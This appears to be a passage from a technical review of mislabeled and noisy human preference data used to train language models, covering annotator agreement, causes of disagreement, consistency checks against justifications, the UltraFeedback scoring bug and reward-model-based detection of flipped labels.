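| 70% | Trained staff with outside annotators, on 209 pairs with ties allowed | *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* |

The agreement rates are not directly comparable because they depend on the number of options. Random choices agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two, so 46% agreement on a four-way choice is well above chance. Ties also lower agreement. In the test with 209 pairs, the trained and outside annotators chose opposite responses in only 4.5% of cases. In another 25.5%, one group preferred a response and the other called a tie. So only about one disagreement in seven could be a flipped label.

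The rise to 77% came after researchers began working closely with their labellers. This suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from unclear instructions, though the labellers may also have learned to imitate the researchers' tastes.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states that many datasets contain more than 20% noise, citing four papers from 2023. It is easy to confuse a disagreement rate with an error rate in figures like this. When two annotators disagree on 23% of pairs, each is wrong on only about 13% if the disagreements come from independent errors, and neither is wrong if they come from differences in taste.

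*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for five public datasets. The estimates come from Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
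| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These figures, which Pan and colleagues call noise ratios, are the shares of samples that were flagged, and nobody confirmed that the flagged labels were wrong. A model that could not predict the labels at all would contradict about half of them, which is close to the result for SHP. So SHP's high figure may only mean that its labels are hard to predict, either because they are wrong or because people's tastes differ.

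The method could also have inflated the figures. Pan and colleagues train reward models on one response at a time. If they ran Cleanlab the same way, it could flag the better of two bad responses as mislabeled, because that response would be bad but labeled good.

Agreement in cleaned datasets looks too good because the cleaning rules keep labels that agree. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 before cleaning. It rises to 0.843 after they drop outlying labels and pairs with widely spread labels, and to 0.878 without ties. These increases come from the filtering rather than from more careful labeling.

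Random labels show how strong this effect is. Suppose three annotators each roll a die to pick one of NVIDIA's six preference strengths, from −3 to 3 without 0. Any two of them favour the same response 50% of the time. NVIDIA's spread rule keeps 60 of the 216 possible sets of three labels. In 54 of these, all three annotators favour the same response, so agreement between pairs of annotators rises to 93%. NVIDIA also removes sets whose average rounds to 0, which eliminates the other six and raises agreement to 100%.

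The share of discarded pairs says more about quality. Three random annotators would lose 72% of pairs to the spread rule, while HelpSteer2 lost 10%. (Some HelpSteer2 pairs had up to five annotators, which makes it easier to find three labels close together.)

### Sorting disagreements by cause

NVIDIA's annotators therefore weren't guessing, but this doesn't explain why they disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for reasons in HelpSteer2, with the discarded labels restored, and in MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

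They built a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, then three of them applied it to 50 new pairs from each. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
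| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors. Even the last row covers flaws in the responses, not annotators' errors as such. An annotator makes a mistake by missing a flaw, but not by noticing it and considering it minor.

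However, the list of causes has no category for an annotator clicking the wrong response by mistake. Such a mistake leaves no trace in the responses, so a researcher who compares them later will look for a reason in the text. They will usually find one, because nearly any two responses differ in length or format. A useful control would be to flip some labels on pairs where all annotators agreed, then measure how often researchers found a sensible cause for the false disagreement. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

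Still, wrong clicks alone are unlikely to explain why 39% of MultiPref pairs diverge. If all four annotators always preferred the same response, about 12% of labels would have to be flipped to produce that much divergence, which seems far too many for wrong clicks, though not for misjudgements.

It is less clear whether strong clashes are real disagreements. In 11% of MultiPref pairs, some annotators rated one response significantly better while others rated the other significantly better. If all annotators had the same strong preference on each pair, accidentally flipping only 3% of labels could produce this many clashes. Slips could therefore account for a fair share of strong clashes, though most ordinary disagreement is probably not clerical error.

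For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Unlike the original annotators, the relabellers could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

By majority vote, the relabellers preferred the originally rejected response in 25% of cases and called both responses bad in another 25%. They then studied two groups of comparisons: those on which they disagreed among themselves, and those on which they agreed that both responses were bad. They found six sources of unreliability:

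| Source | Low agreement among relabellers | Both responses bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling by people | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 4% | 36% |

The 2% is a share of only the comparisons on which the relabellers disagreed, so it isn't the error rate for HH-RLHF as a whole. If an original label is an obvious mistake, the relabellers will tend to agree that the rejected response was better, and the comparison won't be in that group. Such mistakes are more likely to be in the 25% where the relabellers preferred the rejected response, but Yeh and colleagues give no breakdown for these.

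The 25% is not the error rate either. The relabellers work in the same laboratory and may share tastes that the original annotators did not. Even the paper's example of a clear mistake is debatable. In it, a user calls board games a great idea for a date, then asks for "any others". The chosen response offers to invent a custom board game, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking. Yeh and colleagues prefer the rejected response but acknowledge that the user may have wanted more board games.

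Forcing annotators to choose a winner is a problem when both responses are bad. In one comparison, both responses help a user plan a burglary. Neither choice is right, so it makes little sense to call either one a mistake.

### Asking annotators to stand by their reasons

In all these studies, outsiders guess why a label looks wrong. *VariErr NLI* instead counts a label as an error only if everyone who gave it later rejects their own reasons for it. Its annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they could give more than one label.

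Four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for 500 items. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations without seeing who had written them. They upheld 1,712 of their own, or 89%. In 1,601 cases, or 83%, at least two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

Counting each label once per item, the first round produced 878 labels. Of these, 749 survived the annotators' own review and 642 survived the peer test. (The paper also says that annotators identified errors in 188 items. This must include items where someone rejected an explanation but the label survived, as only 129 labels lost all their support.)

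If every item has at least one sound label, the first round had 378 additional labels that could be mistakes. The annotators' own review removed about a third of them, and the peer test would have removed about 62%. By this rough estimate, the share of wrong-looking labels counted as mistakes nearly doubles when annotators judge each other's labels instead of their own, even though the people and the reasons are the same.

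The two tests gave different results for one item. In its first sentence, a newspaper's price for preprints, or advertising inserts, might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. In the second, they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because 5 cents is not $5. That annotator later rejected this reasoning, since a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum. The label is therefore an error by the paper's definition, even though two of the three peers accepted the reasoning.

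The rates don't carry over directly to preference data. All 500 items came from a collection of examples that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and sentence inference leaves less room for taste than preference judgments do. But the method should transfer well. An annotator who chose a response because it was short will probably still like short responses a month later, but one who praised A and clicked B should notice that the reason doesn't fit the label.

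This approach can both overcount and undercount mistakes, though. The annotators saw everyone's explanations in the second round, so some may have given up a sound label because another person argued well. Others may have defended a label they never meant to give, as annotators did in *Aligning to Illusions* when they didn't notice that experimenters had swapped their choices.

### What filtering inconsistent annotators removes

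Developers who can't question every annotator may prefer to drop the least consistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings. They drew groups of five annotators and took the majority verdict on each prompt, counting ratings above 50 out of 100 as harmful. Dropping the inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

The filter may have removed noise. Annotators in the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so unstable answers may have made dangerous prompts look acceptable. Random answers would have this effect because they pull the average towards the middle of the scale. The conflicting ratings of the reactor prompts show that some answers are unstable.

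The other reading is that the filter removed people with more permissive views. This is plausible because of how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues measure how consistently an annotator rates different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm. An annotator who rates every self-harm prompt as dangerous counts as consistent, while one who accepts a question about avoiding the risks but objects to a neutral request for methods counts as less consistent. Yet elsewhere in the paper, the researchers treat a stated safety purpose as a good reason for a lower harm rating. Their measure can therefore penalise annotators for a distinction the researchers endorse.

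The filter doesn't seem to target any demographic group, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. But people can share a view without sharing a background, and the 13-point gap suggests that the filter changes which views count.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret. In the paper's appendix, keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators flips 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half flips 11. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Since both halves produce flips, some flips probably result from removing half the annotators, regardless of which half. A fair test would compare these counts with the number of prompts that flip when a random half is dropped.

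On this evidence, filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts the verdicts but may not improve them. Asking the permissive annotators to rate the same prompts again would help show what the filter removes. It is removing opinions if their ratings stay low, and noise if the ratings scatter.

### Standards that rise over time

Even repeating a question can give misleading results if people's standards have changed since they first answered it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions never changed, so any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

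For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in each of 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The extra votes replaced votes for a winner, and the share of ties stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues explain this with an acceptance threshold. A voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls below the threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. The threshold rises as people get used to better models. They may also look more closely and notice more flaws.

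The same voters, whom Chen and colleagues tracked by internet address, became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the trend does not depend on a change in who votes. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had arrived in 2023. Seeing a strong model in the previous round made no difference, which suggests a slow change in expectations rather than a brief contrast with the last round. The trend also held for easy English prompts and in each of the seven most common languages. But the researchers didn't have the prompt text, so they can't rule out that people asked harder questions in ways their categories missed.

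Choices between responses were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. So a preference for A over B should stay valid over time, but a rating of a single response, such as "acceptable" or 4 out of 5, may become outdated.

A change in standards affects any attempt to find mistakes by rejudging old data. Someone who calls two responses bad today may have been right to accept one of them two years ago. The HH-RLHF responses date from 2022, so higher standards may account for some of the 25% of comparisons in which Yeh's relabellers rejected both. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues suggest having people judge a fixed set of old pairs in every period. When they used other models' pairs to estimate the monthly change and subtracted it, a model's average rise fell from 1.40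 points a month to 0.19.

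## How does a verifier compare a label with what the annotator said and did?

A consistency check compares a label with what the same annotator wrote, marked or did at about the same time. This avoids the risk of rejudging old labels by standards that have risen since. The verifier only has to work out which response the annotator thought was better, which is usually easier than deciding which one is better.

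### The four steps

In an invented example, a reader asks a library's helpdesk how to renew a loan, and a language model drafts two replies. According to Response 1, readers can renew online until the due date, while Response 2 tells them to come to the desk. The librarian prefers Response 1 but clicks the button for Response 2.

The first step is to gather everything the librarian recorded:

| Field | Content |
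|---|---|
| Preference label | 2 (Response 2 better) |
| Justification | "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2. Nobody needs to come to the desk for this." |
| Accuracy ratings | Response 1: 5 out of 5. Response 2: 2 out of 5 |
| Reply sent to the reader | "You can renew the book online until Friday." |

The verifier also needs both responses in the order the annotator saw them. If the annotation tool shuffled them on screen but the dataset stores them in their original order, "Response 1" can mean one text in the justification and the other in the label. The check would then flag many correct labels.

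Next, the verifier infers the librarian's preference from every field except the label. The justification names Response 1, the ratings favour it, and the reply repeats its advice. It's best to hide the label during this step, because a language model that has been shown a label of 2 may read a vague sentence as support for Response 2 and miss a flipped label. The verifier should also be free to answer "tie" or "unclear", because a forced guess about a vague justification can cause a false alarm.

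The comparison needs only a simple program. Here the inferred preference is Response 1 but the label is Response 2, which is a preference mismatch. The program can also compare the strength of the preference, but a label of "slightly better" when the annotator said "much better" is weak evidence of a mistake, since people often choose such words loosely.

Finally, the verifier flags the label and gives a reason, such as "The label names Response 2, but the justification begins '@Response 1 is better'. The ratings and the reply also favour Response 1." A reviewer can confirm this in a few seconds. Without the reason, they would have to search the whole record for the problem.

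The extra fields help show which side of the contradiction is wrong. A librarian who really preferred Response 2 would probably have rated it higher and told the reader to come to the desk. A wrong click is therefore more likely than a typing error in the justification, though only the librarian can confirm it.

### Matching standard sentences

If annotators word their justifications in a standard way, the verifier can be a few lines of code. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues gave annotators little guidance on wording but told them to call the responses "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". They then split the justifications into sentences and searched for a preference statement, such as "@Response 1 is better".

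| Where the preference statement appears | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| First sentence only | 57.6% |
| First and last sentences | 27.5% |
| Last sentence only | 7.3% |
| Nowhere | 7.6% |

92.4% of the justifications contain a statement that a program can compare with the score. In the library example, the program would flag the record because the justification contains "@Response 1 is better" but the label is 2. When a justification has such a statement at both the start and the end, the program could also check whether the two contradict each other. NVIDIA deleted the second statement to avoid repetition, so this check would have to run before that deletion.

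Matching simple patterns can also introduce errors. A search for "@Response 1 is better" would match "@Response 1 is better formatted, but @Response 2 is correct", even though the annotator probably prefers Response 2. Someone should therefore read the whole justification before changing a label.

In the 7.6% of justifications without a statement, some annotators listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the responses. Others compared only one aspect, or called the responses equal even though the form had no such option. Wang and colleagues left these justifications out of the published set. They had considered asking a language model to restructure them, but decided the extra data was not worth the risk of the model making things up.

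They also considered adding the missing sentence automatically from the score, but rejected this because the result might be repetitive or contradict the rest of the text. This repair would also seriously weaken a consistency check, because a sentence made from the score always agrees with the score, so a flipped label would be given a reason that matches it. If the new sentence contradicted the annotator's own words, that contradiction would be useful evidence of a flip, but a pattern match would find only that the new sentence agrees with the score.

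Similar totals don't show that each label agrees with its justification. NVIDIA selected one justification for each pair, and 53.6% of these favour Response 2, compared with 53.3% of the final labels among all pairs with a winner. These percentages could be just as close if many labels were flipped, as long as similar numbers were flipped in each direction. NVIDIA picked each justification at random from the annotators whose score equalled the final label, so it could still have selected a text that contradicts its annotator's score.

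A program can also compare the label with the separate ratings of the two responses. In HelpSteer2, the difference in helpfulness ratings has a correlation of 0.90 with the final preference, so a label that goes against a large difference is worth rechecking. A preference between equally rated responses isn't suspicious, because annotators still consistently favoured one response in 45.5% of such pairs.

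NVIDIA's guidelines also tell annotators to choose "slightly better" only if the responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well, and "much better" if only one is correct. Suppose the librarian had clicked "Response 1 slightly better" but rated the responses 5 and 2 for accuracy. The librarian would have picked the intended response but broken the guidelines, so a verifier that checks this rule finds misapplied instructions as well as slips.

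### Reading the justification with a language model

A pattern match would find no preference in "Why send people to the desk for this?", but a language model could infer that the librarian prefers the other response.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used a model in this way on a dataset about privacy. Each of its 1,350 pairs contains two versions of an action by an AI agent, such as an email, and annotators choose the one they prefer. They also tick boxes to show whether each version leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant, and they explain their choice. In the paper's example, an aid worker needs to send a colleague a list of families who should get extra food. One email gives only names, family sizes and registration numbers, while the other adds the children's malnutrition measurements. The annotator preferred the shorter email, ticked "leak" for the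 other and named the medical details in the explanation, so the choice, boxes and explanation were consistent.

Tamber and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, audit every explanation. Their prompt tells the model to check the annotator's own work and not to decide what the right answer is. The audit has four parts:

- **Quality.** The model scores the explanation from 1 to 5. A 3 requires at least one specific detail from a response, and a 4 requires an explicit comparison with details from both. The model also tags problems, such as judging only by style.
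- **Preference.** It determines which side the explanation argues for: A, B, "tie or unsure" or "unclear". It adds a confidence from 0 to 1 and a supporting quotation.
- **Boxes.** It lists clear statements about leaks or omissions that contradict the ticked boxes, ignoring hedged remarks.
- **Grounding.** It checks whether details that the annotator mentions really appear in the response or story they refer to.

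On the library record, the second part should return "Response 1" and quote the opening of the justification. The grounding check could catch a different mistake, such as the librarian praising Response 2 for explaining online renewal when only Response 1 does. That would probably mean the librarian had confused the two responses. Comparing the label with the justification would miss this mistake because the two would agree.

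The audit's main weakness is that the model's input includes the preference button, which could bias the model towards the recorded choice when the explanation is ambiguous. A safer design would have the model infer the preference without the button, then have a program compare that inference with the recorded choice.

Tamber and colleagues manually reviewed annotators with a high share of flagged explanations and, if their work was poor, removed everything they had submitted. Each removal lost little data because each person labelled only six pairs. But this method would not fix the librarian's slip, since one wrong click by a careful person doesn't produce a high share of flags.

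The final dataset has 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Annotators agree on 78.1% of preferences, with a kappa of 0.606. These figures describe the cleaned data, so they don't show how much the audit improved it.

### Comparing labels with actions

Airbnb's verifier can draw on the conversation with the customer as well as on the forms. Zhao and colleagues give the prompt for one of its tasks, finding cases where a support agent used information that the system lacked without recording it. They do not name the model that runs that prompt.

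The model receives the conversation, the agent's reply and the list of documents and facts that the agent recorded. It has to read the customer's problem, review the list and the reply, and decide whether the listed items are enough to resolve the problem. It answers in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with two fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| missing_agreement_reason | A short, specific reason for the verdict |
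| missing_agreement | 1 if the recorded knowledge is insufficient, 0 if it is sufficient |

The second name is confusing because a 1 looks like agreement but signals a problem. A program that treated it as an agreement score would pass the suspect records and flag the sound ones. The order of the fields is sensible, though, because language models write from start to finish, so the model has to give a reason before a verdict.

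Suppose the librarian's reply had added that readers can't renew a book that someone else has reserved. If neither the documents nor the librarian's list contains that rule, the verifier should return 1 and name the missing rule.

But the prompt doesn't quite match the error it is meant to find. The model judges whether the listed items resolve the customer's problem, while the error is a failure to record something the agent used. If no policy covers the customer's problem, an agent may record everything they used and still get a 1. Asking whether the reply contains any important detail missing from the list would be more direct.

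Airbnb hid the agents' labels from its human and model reviewers to reduce bias. Airbnb can't fully hide the labels for missing knowledge, because the reviewers need to see the agent's list to judge it.

Airbnb measured the quality of its labels by averaging the results from human and model reviewers. It compared labels from its live system with labels from an older process, in which annotators worked on past cases in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool.

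| Label | Agreement with reviewers, older process | Agreement with reviewers, live system |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred draft | 63.5% | 83.2% |
| Decision to use a draft | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Relevance of documents | 43.6% | 92.3% |

Agents handling a case have good reason to read the documents carefully, which may explain the large rise in the last row. But the tools also changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from live work.

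The figure for preferences is less reliable. In Airbnb's separate experiment on timing, which used the live tool, the model verifier agreed with only 62.6% of the preferences that agents recorded during the conversation. The other 37% seems far too many to be explained by wrong clicks and typing errors. Reviewers who couldn't see the label may have judged the drafts for themselves. If so, the 37% includes differences of opinion about which draft was better, and the verifier was doing more than checking consistency.

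### Checking while the annotator works

A check that runs before the annotator submits has a great advantage, because the person who knows the intended answer is still there.

The PrivacyAlign form has several such checks, all simple rules. It rejects explanations shorter than 12 words and ticked boxes with descriptions shorter than six. It also warns annotators if they prefer the only response they marked as leaking, call a tie between responses with different boxes ticked, or finish in under 90 seconds. Annotators can dismiss these warnings, which makes sense because someone might accept a minor leak if the other email leaves out what the recipient needs. A similar rule would have caught the librarian's slip at once, because they had given the chosen response the lower accuracy rating.

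The form also helps with misjudgments. After the annotator submits a first answer, a language model lists the information in each response and points out what appears in only one of them. It does not assess privacy. The annotator can then revise the answer. Because the list appears only after the first answer, it can reveal an oversight without influencing that answer.

*RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general live verifier at Uber AI Solutions. It checks conversations that annotators write, but its design could also work for preference labels. A language model first splits the written guidelines into separate rules. It checks that each rule contains only one requirement and doesn't overlap with another, and it splits or merges rules that fail. Each rule then goes to the cheapest suitable checker, and all the checks run at the same time.

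To test the system, Malreddy and colleagues used language models to write 20 rules and a set of conversations that followed them. The models then added exactly one violation to each conversation.

| Type of rule | Example | Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Each message has 20–150 words | Ordinary code | 100% | 100% |
| Simple | The first message includes a greeting | Gemini 3 Flash | 90.8% | 82.4% |
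| Subjective | The tone is professional | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2% | 87.6% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of violations that the system flags. Their harmonic mean, F1, was 0.749 overall. For subjective rules, about three flags in five were wrong. Malreddy and colleagues attribute many of these errors to ambiguous rules, since reasonable people can disagree about what counts as professional.

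Precision also depends on how many mistakes the data contains. The system caught about 91% of the violations overall, with a precision of 62–67%, or roughly one false flag for every two conversations. If each conversation had contained five violations instead of one, the same number of false flags would have been a much smaller share of all flags. Real annotators made none of the mistakes in the test, and language models supplied the correct answers for the simple and subjective rules.

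Splitting up the rules made the system fast, with a median time of 2.3 seconds, compared with 36.9 seconds when Gemini 3 Pro checked them all in one prompt. But the single prompt was better on subjective rules, with an F1 of 0.612 instead of 0.551, perhaps because judging tone requires context that splitting removes. A verifier for preference labels may have the same problem, because a sentence that praises Response 1 can be a concession in an argument for Response 2.

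Uber then used the system for a month in its regular work. Annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the flagged errors, and Malreddy and colleagues count the other 18% as false positives. This is a good sign that the flags were useful, but it doesn't measure precision, because a hurried annotator may accept a wrong flag to get on with the job or dismiss a correct one. Malreddy and colleagues also note that annotators gained experience and the interface improved during the period. They present flags as suggestions that don't block the work, partly because people start to ignore flags after too many false alarms.

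Another risk of live checks is that the librarian could resolve the mismatch by rewriting the justification to fit the mistaken click, instead of correcting the click. This would hide the flipped label from every later check. The warning should therefore show the label and the justification side by side, and the librarian should have to state which response they prefer before changing the label or the justification.

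### Letting a model supply the reasons

The checks so far rely on the annotator's own words or actions. In *VariErr NLI*, the annotators also returned later to judge their own explanations, which is slow and expensive. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) instead used language models to write and judge the explanations, for the same 500 items about whether one sentence follows from another.

Zuo and colleagues' method starts with a pair of sentences and a possible label. A model writes every distinct explanation it can think of for that label, and may write none. It then scores each explanation from 0 to 1 for how well it supports the label. If all the explanations for a label score below a chosen threshold, the label counts as an error. They tested two Llama and two Qwen models, each in a small version with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a large one with 70 or 72 billion.

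The models justified too many labels. They explained an average of 2.87 to 3 of the three possible labels for each item, while human annotators explained 1.76. This left the scoring step to filter out most of the weak explanations, and the scores depended heavily on how the explanations were presented. Average scores were between 0.71 and 0.85 when a model was given one explanation at a time, but between 0.50 and 0.73 when it was given all its explanations for an item together. Someone building a verifier for preference labels could apply this by giving it the best case for each response before asking for a verdict.

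Zuo and colleagues then ranked the human labels from most to least suspicious by score and compared the ranking with the errors that the annotators had found in their own work. These errors made up 14.7% of the labels. The best setup was the large Llama model given explanations from all four models. Of its 100 most suspicious labels, 31 were errors, compared with 24 for Datamaps, an older method that doesn't use explanations, and about 15 for a random choice. It was also the only one of 12 setups to beat Datamaps on average precision, which summarises the whole ranking (26.8 against 22.8). Picking the best of 12 on the same data makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new data.

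This modest result is not surprising. Annotators who reread their own explanations can recognise that they made a mistake, but EVADE's model writes its own explanations, so it can only judge whether a label is defensible. In the library example, it could write that a visit to the desk lets staff check for reservations, and accept the flipped label for a reason the librarian never had. This problem should be worse with preference data, since there is usually something good to say about either response. EVADE could still help find labels that nobody could sensibly defend, but it is a poor substitute for reading what the annotator wrote.

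### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

The clearest success of a consistency check involved UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 evaluated responses from other models. It contains 63,967 prompts and 255,864 responses, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). GPT-4 rated each response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also wrote a critique with an overall score from 1 to 10. According to the prompt template in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-4 gave the critique and the overall score in the same answer, so they should agree.

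In 2023 the data annotation company Argilla sorted the preferred responses by overall score and read some of those at the top. Many had the highest score, 10, but a highly negative critique. Argilla found hundreds of these cases by hand and later concluded that there were about 2,000.

The cause was a bug. In *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, posted on GitHub, dvsrepo (2023) explained that responses with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones such as 10, 8 or 7.5. A program seems to have multiplied the low scores by ten, perhaps because it mistook them for fractions of the full score.

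To find the affected records, another contributor ran the critiques through a small model that estimates how positive a text is, from 0 to 1. The model received only the critique, so the record's score could not influence its estimate. About 1,800 records had a score of at least 10 and a positivity estimate below 0.3, and the contributor judged most of them to need correction.

The check worked even though the small language model it used was crude. In one critique, GPT-4 wrote that a response had ignored the instruction and contained no output. The small model scored this critique 0.99, almost entirely positive, possibly because it ended with polite advice. It scored another critique with a similar complaint 0.0002. The check must therefore have missed some cases, so 1,800 is only an estimate.

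The bug was easy to find because the contradiction was so large. Even a poor reader can notice a useless response with a perfect score. The method was less helpful for scores from 8 up to 10. The contributor looked at records in that range with extremely negative critiques and found that most of the answers were imperfect but acceptable. A critic can list many faults in a good answer, so a negative tone alone does not show that a score is wrong.

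Argilla also released a new version of the dataset in which the preferred response differs in about half of the cases. Argilla attributes the change to a new scoring rule, so it doesn't show that the bug corrupted half the labels. The new version ranks the responses by the average of GPT-4's four separate ratings instead of correcting the overall scores.

Each prompt has one preferred response, so the 2,000 suspect records could have changed the preferred response for at most about 3% of the 63,967 prompts. The bug would then account for only about 3 of the 50 percentage points, or about 6 if Argilla missed as many cases as it found. The remaining changes come from the new rule, under which a response with a slightly lower overall score can be preferred because it has better ratings for honesty or truthfulness.

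Those changes are not corrections in the same sense, because GPT-4 produced both sets of scores and either could be the better guide. Argilla did not settle which set would produce a better model after the overall scores were repaired.

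## How can wrong labels be found when the annotator left no explanation?

Many preference datasets, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contain only a prompt, two responses and a label. A verifier then has no justification or separate ratings to check the label against. It can instead use the labels on similar pairs, judge the responses again, or examine the rest of the annotator's work.

### Labels that contradict a reward model

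A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so its scores predict which response annotators would usually choose. To check a label, a program scores both responses and calculates the reward margin, which is the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the one they rejected. A negative margin means the label goes against the model's prediction.

A reward model can help find a wrong label even if it trained on that label, because correct labels on similar pairs outweigh it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes an early test with ten reward models trained on the same data in different orders. For each pair, the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. On one pair, the margin averaged −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so every model scored the rejected response higher despite having trained on the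 label. The paper treats a negative average as a possible wrong label and an average near zero as a sign of an ambiguous pair.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a method for sending only the hardest pairs to human annotators. Its researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels. The model scored the rejected response above the preferred one in 25% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. The researchers flipped all these labels and used the result as the truth in their experiments.

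That is a strong assumption, because the earlier test with 300,000 artificial labels showed that a rate of 25% could arise without any mistakes. *RLTHF* itself warns that ranking pairs by reward mixes wrong labels with hard pairs.

### The chance of a flip at a given margin

Suppose that a share e of all labels are flipped, regardless of the pair. Let p be the probability that the annotator really preferred the response that the label names. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p = sigmoid(margin). The label can come about in two ways:

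- The annotator preferred the named response and the label is correct. The probability is (1 − e) × p.
- The annotator preferred the other response and the label is flipped. The probability is e × (1 − p).

The chance of a flip is the second probability divided by the sum of both:

chance of a flip = e(1 − p) / ((1 − e)p + e(1 − p))

| Margin | 3% of labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
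| 2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 0 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| −2 | 19% | 45% | 65% |
| −5 | 82% | 94% | 97% |

At a margin of −2, the label is probably a sincere minority choice if 10% of labels are flipped, and probably a mistake if 20% are. The chance of a mistake reaches 50% at margins of −3.5, −2.2 and −1.4 for the three flip rates in the table. A developer needs to know the flip rate to set a threshold, but is usually still trying to find it out.

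The formula also needs margins that reflect people's real preferences, but the reward model learned from labels that include flips. As the earlier single-pair example showed, the margin cannot grow beyond about 2.2 when 10% of labels are flipped. For a model that fits such labels perfectly, −2 is close to the most extreme margin possible, and the chance of a flip there is about 82%, not the 45% that the formula gives. By contrast, an overconfident model's margins are too large. The table therefore illustrates how the evidence works, but does not give error rates for any particular reward model.

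### Committees of reward models

A single reward model has biases, such as scoring long answers too highly. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data, two of which use several reward models to reduce the effect of these biases.

One approach trains eight models on the dataset from different random starting points and averages their margins. This removes chance differences between training runs, but not mistakes that many annotators share, because all eight models learn them. The method also flags a fixed share of the labels, between 10% and 40%, starting with the lowest margins, so it would flag labels even in a dataset with no mistakes.

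The other approach combines votes from six publicly available reward models. A model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Yeh and Li test a strict rule, which flags a label only if all six models vote against it, and a looser rule, which flags a label if more than half do.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped, and each model identifies the better response 80% of the time, independently of the others:

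| Rule | Flipped labels caught | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| At least four of six | 90% | 1.7% | 86% |
| All six | 26% | 0.006% | 99.8% |

The majority rule flags fewer correct labels and misses fewer flipped ones than a single model does. The strict rule flags almost no correct labels but misses three-quarters of the flipped ones. Real committees will do worse because their models make some of the same errors. If all six models favour long answers, all six can vote against a correct label for a short answer.

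### Hölder-DPO: making flipped labels easier to spot

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats the language model as its own reward model:

reward = β × log(probability of the response now / probability before DPO training)

A response's reward rises as training makes that response more likely, and β sets the scale. Each pair has a reward margin, and s = sigmoid(margin) is the probability the model assigns to the label.

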